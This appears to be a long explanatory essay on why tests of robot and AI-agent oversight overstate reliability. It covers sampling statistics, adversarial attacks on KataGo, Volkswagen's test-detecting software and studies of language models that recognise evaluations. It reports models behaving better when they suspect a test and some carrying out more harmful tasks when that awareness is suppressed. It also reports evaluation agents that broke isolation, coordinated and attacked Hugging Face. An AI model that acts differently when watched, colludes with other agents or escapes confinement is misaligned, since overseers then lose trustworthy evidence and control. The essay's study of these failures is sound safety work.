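They also suggest counting a failure as a new kind if none of the fixes already in place would have dealt with it. Suppose a delivery robot's supervisor misreads a police officer's wave, and the company changes its procedure to prevent that mistake. If a second supervisor then makes the same mistake, the failure is not a new kind. The guarantee still requires the developer to draw test tasks from the pattern of use after release, or from a different pattern with a known relation to it. If the pattern of use changes, for example because an opponent seeks out the gaps, the old bound no longer applies.

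### What a clean record is worth

A system that passes every test run may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is F, the chance of getting through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of F at which this chance drops to 5 per cent. This bound is roughly 3/n, or about 0.9 per cent for 350 runs.

The word "independent" matters a great deal here. Oktenli's simulated controller went through 350 runs in seven scenarios. Suppose that a test of that size had 50 runs per scenario and produced no failures at all. Runs of the same script share the same events, the same simulated supervisor and the same omissions, so the second run adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians deal with this through the design effect, which is

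1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per script and ρ the correlation between the results of runs that share a script. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of tests. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, and the 350 runs are worth about 14 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.9 per cent to about 20 per cent.

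The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption made for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed correlation within a script | Effective number of tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 20% |
| 1 | 7 | 35% |

Testers cannot tell which row applies from a record with no failures, because they need some failures to estimate the correlation. The formula is also only approximate when failures are this rare, but it is still useful for planning tests. With seven scripts and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of tests can never exceed 14, even if the tester runs each script a million times. Writing 350 different scripts and running each once would be much more informative.

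Even the 20 per cent bound applies only to situations like the seven in the test. It would also apply to real use if someone had picked the seven at random from it, but people don't choose scripted situations that way.

Counting failures on the road instead of in a simulator would take too long. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. If the cars' death rate were 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would require 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

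Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety before release by test driving alone, and that they need other methods, including simulation. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, but all those cars would be on the road before the test was finished. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to the System Safety mailing list, objects that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. It argues that developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, and that the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence they already have. The writer still finds strong claims hard to prove.

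The mileage problem is severe because deaths are rare. For reported crashes, which are far more common, Kalra and Paddock calculate a failure-free distance of only 1.6 million miles, about a month of driving for the same fleet of 100 cars. Many governance claims are modest enough to test this way. To support a claim that supervisors handle at least 99 per cent of requests correctly, a company would need about 300 independent requests in a row without a mistake. It could collect that many everyday requests, but collecting 300 that involve police cordons would take much longer.

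By 1993, engineers had worked out the limits of testing for systems that must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of more than a million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Fixing bugs does not remove this problem. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the reliability they wanted and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take 340,000 years.

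Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what a period of perfect operation should lead someone to expect. For an observer with no prior information, the chance that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a 9 per cent chance of running another 10,000. An observer can be more confident only if they had good reasons before the test, such as a simple design or long experience with a similar one. Both figures also depend on the test resembling real use.

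Butler and Finelli describe a case in which fast testing works, that of systems that rarely receive inputs, and it suits governance. If each test takes a tenth of a second, as they assume in their table, a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would still need more than a million years of testing. A system that handles one input a day would need 1.3 years, and one that handles one input a month would need 16 days. They considered such slow systems irrelevant to their subject, real-time control. But a delivery robot may face a decision about a police cordon only once every few months, and a simulator can stage a cordon in moments. Simulation could therefore provide enough tests for even a demanding reliability claim, provided that the simulated cordons are as varied as the real ones.

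### The reply from scenario-based testing

Scenario-based testing does not require picking scenarios by hand or running them equally often. One alternative is importance sampling, which DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes in three steps: finding the region where failures are likely, aiming the tests at it, and calculating a statistically valid failure probability from the results. The calculation corrects for the extra testing in that region.

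The tester corrects for oversampling a situation by weighting its failures. If the situation makes up a share p of real use and a share q of the test runs, each failure in it counts as p/q of a failure. Suppose a police cordon coincides with a lost connection on one trip in 10,000. In a thousand ordinary runs, the tester would probably never see this combination. If she devotes 500 of the thousand runs to it and 100 of them fail, each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the combination contributes an estimated two failures per 100,000 trips. Ordinary sampling would require hundreds of thousands of runs to learn this.

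Importance sampling makes rare situations practical to test, but only if they are already in the simulator. It also needs a value for p from outside the simulator. If the lost connection and the cordon really coincide on one trip in 1,000, perhaps because crowds around a cordon overload the network, the estimate is ten times too low, and more runs would not reveal the mistake.

Catalogues based on recorded data can supply both situations and their frequencies. The German PEGASUS project based virtual tests on observations of real conditions, and the University of Warwick contributed the Safety Pool Scenario Database. *Intersection of Autonomy with Governance* (rahulrazdan, 2025), a master's-level course page, describes such collections as valuable but notes that nobody knows how complete they are and that developers' algorithms can become over-optimised for them. A system tuned to pass a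 known catalogue will score better on it than in other situations, which widens the difference between f(i) and f(U). Recordings from a company's own fleet also cover only what that fleet has encountered where it operates.

Automated generation goes further, because a program can combine elements in ways that nobody has recorded. OpenSCENARIO 2.0, a language for describing driving scenarios, lets testers build complex situations out of simple ones and vary them at random. According to the course page, this could expose unknown problems. It addresses the combinatorial part of the coverage problem, because a generator that includes cordons, rain and weak connections can combine all three without anyone having thought of that combination. But it cannot produce a passer-by who lifts the cordon tape unless someone has included people who can do that.

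Large language models may supply more scenario elements. In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) propose a system in which a developer states a test goal and a language model drafts a structured scenario, translates it for a particular simulator, examines the results and suggests follow-up tests. In their example, a search-and-rescue drone loses sight of a missing person near dense foliage, in gusting wind with poor satellite navigation. The system would then suggest tests with stronger gusts, other paths for the person or an earlier loss of navigation.

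Those follow-ups would help find the limits of a known weakness, but most are variations on the same scenario. AutonomyLens is an early design, and the paper reports no test results, so it is too soon to say how often the model would propose a kind of situation its users had missed. Agrawal and colleagues regard what to test next and when to stop as unsolved problems. The stopping rule of Li and colleagues could help with the second, but it requires a known relation between the generated scenarios and real use, which a language model does not provide.

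*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) makes the more modest proposal that every claim from a test environment specify which scenarios, faults and rare events it covers, because readers will otherwise assume that the test covered everything. Such disclosure would not increase coverage, but an operator who knew that a 97 per cent success rate came from seven scripts would probably treat it with more caution.

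### Do the catalogues contain governance events?

A catalogue could represent traffic almost perfectly and still omit the events that determine whether oversight works. For example, two managers might give the same robot conflicting orders, or the connection might drop after the supervisor answers but before the robot receives the command. Driving data are an unlikely source for such events, because a street recording of a stationary robot does not show whether it was waiting for a supervisor who had left the desk.

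The descriptions of existing tools suggest that governance events make up at most a small part of what they cover. Agrawal and colleagues describe the standard scenario languages and driving simulators as designed mainly for road networks and traffic rules, with vehicles and pedestrians as the actors. Their own proposal, for drones, adds wind, loss of satellite navigation and communication delays, and allows for changing regulations. A communication delay affects the oversight chain, but they present it as a disturbance to the drone's navigation and control. They do not mention conflicting orders or an absent supervisor. The robot benchmark by Qin and colleagues comes closer because it includes conflicting policies and human reviewers who fail to answer in time, but its designers created the scenarios rather than taking them from operating records.

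This omission should be easier to fix than gaps in street coverage, because the oversight chain is short. If each of its six links can work, work late or fail, there are at most 3⁶, or 729, combinations. Many are equivalent, since a late decision makes no difference if the alert never arrived. A simulator could run them all in an afternoon and show, for instance, whether a robot that has already moved on to another junction can receive a late "yes" and treat it as permission to cross there.

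Running every combination would give values of f but not of p. How often supervisors are away from their desks and how often two instructions conflict vary between organisations, so these figures have to come from each organisation's own records. Those records have faults too. A log may show that a supervisor approved a request but not whether the approval was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives confidence bounds for assessors who are unsure which types of failure have occurred, by assuming the worst case consistent with what they do know. An operator who recorded the outcome of each request as well as the supervisor's answer could justify a stronger reliability claim from the same number of trips.

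## What changes when an opponent, or the system itself, can respond to the test?

Coverage calculations treat the situations a system meets as random. Rain and roadworks do arrive by chance, but a thief will choose a situation that the system handles badly.

Suppose thieves want to lure the delivery robot off its route, and its monitor looks for three kinds of attack. The monitor catches 95 per cent of attempts to jam the phone connection, 90 per cent of attempts to cover a camera, and 40 per cent of forged approvals (messages that appear to come from the supervisor). If a script runs the three equally often, the measured catch rate will be the average, 75 per cent. Thieves who know these figures will forge approvals every time, and the monitor will catch 40 per cent of them.

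The same thing happens with any list of attacks. If d(i) is the detection rate for attack i, and w(i) is that attack's share of the script, then

min d(i) ≤ w(1)d(1) + w(2)d(2) + … + w(n)d(n)

because an average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. The right side is the rate that the script reports. The left side is the rate against an adaptive adversary, an opponent who observes the defence and picks the action that works best against it. The two are equal only if every attack in the script has the lowest detection rate. Adding attacks to the list can lower the left side but never raise it, so if the thieves have a fourth method that the tester never thought of, even 40 per cent may be too high.

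Whether a team reports the average or the worst case also affects what engineers fix. If they raise the detection of jamming from 95 to 99 per cent, the reported average rises to 76.3 per cent, but informed thieves succeed as often as before. A four-point gain in detecting forged approvals would raise the average just as much, and would also raise the worst case to 44 per cent. A team that watches only the average has no reason to prefer the second improvement, and will probably make whichever is easier.

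### How much does a real opponent know?

The worst case can understate reliability by a wide margin, because most thieves have not read the monitor's test results. If half of them know about the weakness and the rest choose at random, the monitor will catch 57.5 per cent. If none of them has the skill to forge an approval, it will catch about 92.5 per cent, which is higher than in the scripted test.

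An attacker's chance of success also depends on how easily he can learn from failure. A thief who tries each of three attacks once on a robot in the street has a 0.3 per cent chance of getting through all three undetected, if the attempts are independent. But if he can buy the same model and practise in a garage, he can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, then tell his friends what he learned. And if nothing happens to him when he is caught, he can keep trying. With 40 per cent detection, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 94 per cent.

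The worst case deserves more weight when opponents can rehearse on a copy, share what they learn or easily try again. These conditions apply to a lot of software and to any robot the public can buy. They apply less well to a one-off military system whose enemy has never seen it and gets only one attempt.

### What simulated opponents leave out

The simplest way to model an opponent is fixed fault injection, in which the simulator triggers a fault at a time or with a probability that the developer set. Qin and colleagues tested their robot monitor this way, with six equally likely violations. The method is repeatable, which makes it good for checking a repair, but a simulated intruder doesn't look for another way in when the monitor blocks it.

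A random attacker varies the timing, strength and combination of attacks, and sometimes finds one the developer had not considered. But it rarely finds attacks that require several correct steps. If an attack needs eight steps, with four options at each, random choice will produce it about once in 65,000 tries, and the attacker learns nothing from getting seven of them right.

A learned attacker is a program that faces the system many times and improves by shifting towards whatever works. It can only learn attacks that the simulator makes possible. If the simulated supervisor has no telephone, the attacker will never learn to phone her and impersonate a police officer. It may also learn to exploit a bug in the simulated physics, which would make the real system look weaker than it is.

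Human opponents can try something that a script leaves out, such as making a telephone call. An organisation can appoint a red team to challenge its plans, often by playing the enemy. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed such teams in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), and its chairman called the department's record in using them "mixed at best". Some teams tried to work out what their sponsor wanted to hear. Others imagined an enemy who thought as they did, or who had too few resources to trouble the side they were testing. Organisers can also restrict what the team may do, as the opposing commander complained they did in the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002.

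The Defense Science Board's example of a successful red team is a US Navy programme that has looked for weaknesses in its own missile submarines since the early 1970s. The board credits stable funding, access to the details of the submarines, and a direct line to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order changes. Few companies that test delivery robots give their red teams all three. Red teams are also slow and expensive, so they usually make too few attempts to calculate a precise rate.

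The best result any test opponent achieves sets an upper limit on the system's worst-case reliability. If a learned attacker gets past the monitor 60 per cent of the time, worst-case reliability is at most 40 per cent, allowing for sampling error. If the attacker fails, the limit stays high, but worst-case reliability may still be low, because a stronger attacker might succeed.

### KataGo

The best experiment on the difference between ordinary and adaptive opponents used the board game Go. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could show KataGo's neural network any position and observe its response, but could not see the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can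 run a copy of a system has this kind of access. The adversary began with random play, trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves.

The first adversary, trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that forbade such passes, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

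A developer with a fixed list of attacks might have stopped at this perfect score. Wang and colleagues also wrote several simple attacks by hand, and none worked well against the repaired program, so a scripted test made from everything known at that point would have rated it robust. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired version, and the adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without look-ahead.

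KataGo searches possible continuations before it moves, but this helped less than one might expect. With 4,096 steps of search, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the new adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original program and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 against the repaired one. At ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

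The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. It can beat KataGo only by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. This is discouraging for any oversight process that starts with the machine detecting that it is failing. A delivery robot with the same flaw would not call its supervisor, because it would not detect a problem.

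### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions with this training and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture. They then trained new opponents against each defended program.

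| Defence | Games won by an old attacker | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 0 of 50 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | under 5% | 81% |
| Different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The table is only a rough comparison, because the amount of search differs between the cells and the two results in the top row come from versions of KataGo released several months apart. Still, all three defences would have done well in a test against an old attacker. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. Two of the three new attackers used variants of the original ring trick. The third used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not legally recapture.

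The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81 per cent of its games against the nine-round version when KataGo used a moderate level of search, but only 4 per cent when KataGo searched eight times as much. A different attacker won 42 per cent even at a very high level of search, but it needed about a quarter of the computing power that went into the defended program. A defender doesn't have to be unbeatable if an attack takes more resources than the attacker gains from it.

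A learned attacker can also fail against a system that is still vulnerable. Three of the intermediate versions in the nine-round experiment looked unusually strong because their attackers did poorly. The final attacker beat all three versions, and Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

It is unclear how far this carries over to the governance of robots and AI agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their adversary also depended on practice against its particular target. It won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never played. Tseng and colleagues, however, argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because an opponent can only place a stone or pass. They note that image classifiers and language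 models also fail badly on inputs designed to defeat them.

Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo after it came out in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses before the 2022 work. For those three years, the program's average performance was a good guide to what would happen in a game. Then one of the researchers, a strong player, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the ring attack by hand. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and other people have since beaten several leading programs the same way. They had learned how to trigger the program's worst case, which was no worse than before.

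### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

An opponent can exploit what a test left out, and a system that recognises the test may behave well only during it.

Volkswagen admitted installing software in several diesel engines that detected official emissions testing and turned on certain pollution controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016). Those controls were off in normal driving, which could improve performance and fuel economy. The cars met the legal standard for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but emitted up to 40 times that standard in normal driving, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

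The official emissions test was a fixed cycle that every manufacturer knew in advance, so the software could recognise it. Repeating the test would have produced the same clean result each time, but measurements of cars in ordinary use did not. In *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the California regulator CARB says that it and the EPA found the software after an analysis by West Virginia University and a non-governmental group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had cast doubt on the cars' emissions. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates that analysis to 2014. The EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015, for models dating back to 2009.

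A short calculation separates the two things that have to happen before recognition distorts a score. Suppose a system behaves properly with probability g when it classifies a situation as a test, and with probability b when it does not. It recognises a share s of real tests, and mistakes a share m of ordinary situations for tests. If its behaviour depends on nothing else, then

test score − score in use = (s − m)(g − b)

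The first bracket measures how well the system tells tests from real use, and the second measures how much its behaviour changes when it detects a test. Both were large for the Volkswagen cars. If either is zero, test detection does not bias the result.

In an invented example, an agent recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 30 per cent of ordinary tasks for tests. It obeys its limits 98 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. Its compliance rate would be 96.4 per cent in testing and 92.4 per cent in use. The gap can also go the other way, because a system that takes more risks when it suspects a simulation, where nothing can get hurt, would look worse in testing than it is.

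### Can AI models tell that it's a test?

Volkswagen installed its software on purpose, but an AI agent built on a large language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about where the record came from. The researchers had chosen these questions because they worked well for that model.

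They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested nine models on 1,000 records and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model worked as an agent.

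Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat those figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, because the models were asked directly. They also assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real-use records came from public collections, which may differ from a company's traffic. The choice of records also affected the results. Which model had produced a real-use record explained about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like it seemed, when ideally it would have explained none.

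Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the remarks a model writes about being tested while it works are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. In six open models, they could separate test prompts from ordinary ones by the models' internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness in the text, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would show it.

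The internal signal may not be what it seems either. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that detectors of this kind respond overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. A model that has only learned to recognise that layout has less insight than the phrase "evaluation awareness" suggests. This makes little practical difference to a test designer, though, because Volkswagen's software detected tests without any insight, and a scripted scenario that runs a thousand times has a very recognisable layout.

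Developers have already lost some results because their tests were repetitive. Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests for extreme misconduct, such as blackmail, from its documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison (2025) quotes. In all three scenarios in the set, the model often said that it was in a test. The set consisted of many similar variants of those three, so Anthropic expected the model to recognise the rest as well, even where it didn't say so. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of another advanced model for a similar reason. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Sonnet 5 model said it was in a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

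### Does recognition change behaviour?

Evidence on how the system itself responds to a test is more mixed. The most direct experiments alter a model's awareness of being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) located the internal activity associated with test awareness in several open models and turned it up or down. When they turned it down in one model, the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from 20 to 42 per cent. Another model showed the opposite pattern, carrying out 36 per cent of such tasks normally, 29 per cent with less awareness and 56 per cent with more, perhaps because it treated the task as an exercise. An ordinary safety test would therefore understate how often the first model carries out harmful tasks and could overstate it for the second.

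Experiments on deception mostly suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested, which makes test results look too good. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from November 2025, describes Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the company suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar result from tests of covert action, in which reasoning about being tested could reduce such actions and removing that reasoning could increase them. Suppressing a feature may also disturb other things in a model, so these experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

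Comparisons that don't alter the model are easier to run, but their results are harder to interpret. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an independent draft, reports that six models refused 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often on prompts from tests than on prompts that resembled real use. But prompts written to test safety probably contain more requests that a model should refuse, and this alone could produce a gap.

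A model can behave differently in tests even when its written reasoning doesn't mention them, so monitoring that reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied a model that its makers had deliberately trained to use type hints, a harmless programming habit, more often in tests. After they resampled its written reasoning until no mention of testing remained, the model still used type hints seven percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65 points. Because this behaviour was trained in, the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary models do the same.

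A serious objection to this concern is that a system may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition, and cites two findings in support. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

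The objection is right in general. An AUROC of 0.89 does not show that a test score is inflated by any particular amount, and for many models the second bracket may be close to zero. This is less reassuring for a developer with one particular agent, which could be among the five and not the twenty. The bracket can also change between versions. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes a study by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute of two open models, OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1. OLMo-3.1, which had the same training data but about three more weeks of one kind of training, stated nearly twice as often that it was in a test. According to the study's title, such awareness "inflates measured safety". So if a newer version of an agent scores better on a governance test, part of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

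### When the test itself fails to hold

A test also relies on assumptions about how well it confines the systems being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. OpenAI gave three investigators, two of them METR staff, access to its records for six days.

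The test wrongly assumed that the agents were isolated. It also assumed that the tasks could be completed, but many of the agents that looked for a way around the rules had been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR concluded that the attack seemed to stem mainly from an interest in how the scoring worked, and less from an attempt to steal the answers. The agents were partly wrong about the scoring and went to great lengths to satisfy a check that OpenAI had apparently never built.

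The investigators could not read all of the about 1,300 very long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, and they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says no important removals went undisclosed. Statements about the agents' motives rest on what the agents wrote, which may be incomplete. The failure of isolation is much more certain because the messages are direct evidence of it.

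Shared messages also make the runs weaker evidence, much as repeating one script does. One shared discovery can change the outcome of hundreds of runs, so 1,200 agents may amount to far fewer independent tests.

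## How do real human supervisors differ from simulated ones?

A simulated supervisor usually consists of a few settings. In the robot trials by Qin and colleagues, the simulator decides at random whether a human has approved a request. In the delivery robot's script, the supervisor answers "no" after two to ten seconds. These simulated supervisors are always at the desk, read every alert, never misjudge a picture and answer within the set time.

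Researchers have measured how real supervisors perform, mostly in cars, where the supervisor sits behind the wheel. A remote supervisor watches through cameras and cannot feel the vehicle move, so the figures below apply only roughly to remote supervision.

### Noticing: the crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

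The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34 per cent of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

The system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms and to let the operator take over. It alerted the operator only at the end of that second, 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

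Uber had assumed that an attentive operator would see a hazard and take control in time. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and probably could have done so in time. But the company had removed safeguards that might have helped an inattentive one. Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was on, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

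Volvo later simulated the crash with its own safety systems on, in 20 variations of how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, although a track test with a real car and a dummy supported its findings.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. A test that sounded an alert and timed her response would probably have found no problem. In the crash she had to notice a hazard without an alert, and Uber had no measurement of her ability to do that. Her case alone is weak evidence of how common such distraction was, but Uber's occasional video checks, which usually followed a report of a problem, identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

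Psychologists call it automation complacency when people monitor a system too little, typically because it rarely fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, which is a problem for scripted tests even if a real person takes part. A tester who wants a lot of results stages a fault every few minutes, so the person expects the next one, whereas the delivery robot's supervisor may wait months before the robot meets a police cordon.

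### Bainbridge's ironies

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this problem is so hard to eliminate through design. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those parts are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot spend more than about half an hour effectively watching a display on which very little happens. Taking over requires skill and an up-to-date understanding of the situation, but an operator who seldom does the task loses the skill and has no reason to keep that understanding current. The machine may also compensate for a developing fault, which hides it from the operator until it is serious.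 If the designers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator is in a poor position to check its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human to intervene, may require the most investment in operator training.

A supervisor's success rate therefore depends partly on how good the automation is, but a simulation usually sets the two separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delivery company improves its robots until requests to one supervisor fall from 200 a month to one, and her error rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent for lack of practice. The company is much better off, because her mistakes fall from 20 a month to about 0.3. But if it still quotes a 90 per cent success rate per request, it overstates how well oversight works when someone needs it.

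### Seeing without understanding

Supervisors can watch a hazard and still not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car with very reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 (28 per cent) still crashed into the object while looking at it. Some of them had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility.

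With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent. Some drivers may also have judged the bag harmless, or trusted the experimenters to keep them safe. The result is still a problem for any company that monitors its supervisors by checking whether they are looking at the screen. These drivers would have passed that check. They were looking, but they did not expect to have to act. The Serve supervisor in Hollywood also saw the scene and misread it.

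A simulation leaves out the supervisor's interpretation if it assumes that a displayed alert has been understood. To include this step, the modeller needs a probability that the supervisor misjudges the picture, and that probability will differ between a blocked pavement and a police officer's wave.

### How long do people take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each study measured how long people took to brake, steer or press a button after a request to take over or a critical event. The 520 average times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

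Circumstances explained much of that range. In comparisons within studies, people took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone. They were 1.41 seconds faster with an audible alert than with a purely visual one, though few studies compared the two. They were one second faster the second time they had to take over, and they took longer when they had more time available.

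Giving a simulated supervisor a fixed average delay, such as 2.72 seconds, hides the slow responses that cause the accidents. Suppose nine out of ten responses take three seconds and the tenth takes 20, for an average of 4.7 seconds. If the robot moves on after ten seconds, real supervisors will be late one time in ten, while a simulated supervisor with a fixed delay of 4.7 seconds will never be late.

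Zhang and colleagues point out that the published average response times leave out people who never responded. In most of the studies, participants also went through several test conditions, so many of the times come from people who had already practised. Both make real supervisors look faster than they are. However, people who know they are in a simulator may feel less urgency and respond more slowly than they would on a road.

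*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later systematic review, gives the same average and range and stresses how strongly the times vary between drivers and situations. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, let drivers in a simulator take back control whenever they felt ready. They took between 1.97 and 25.75 seconds, with a median of 4.56 seconds, which rose to 6.06 when they had been reading a magazine. Nobody had asked them to hurry, so these times don't show that some people need 25 seconds in an emergency, but they do suggest that a designer who plans for the typical supervisor will regularly give slower ones too little time.

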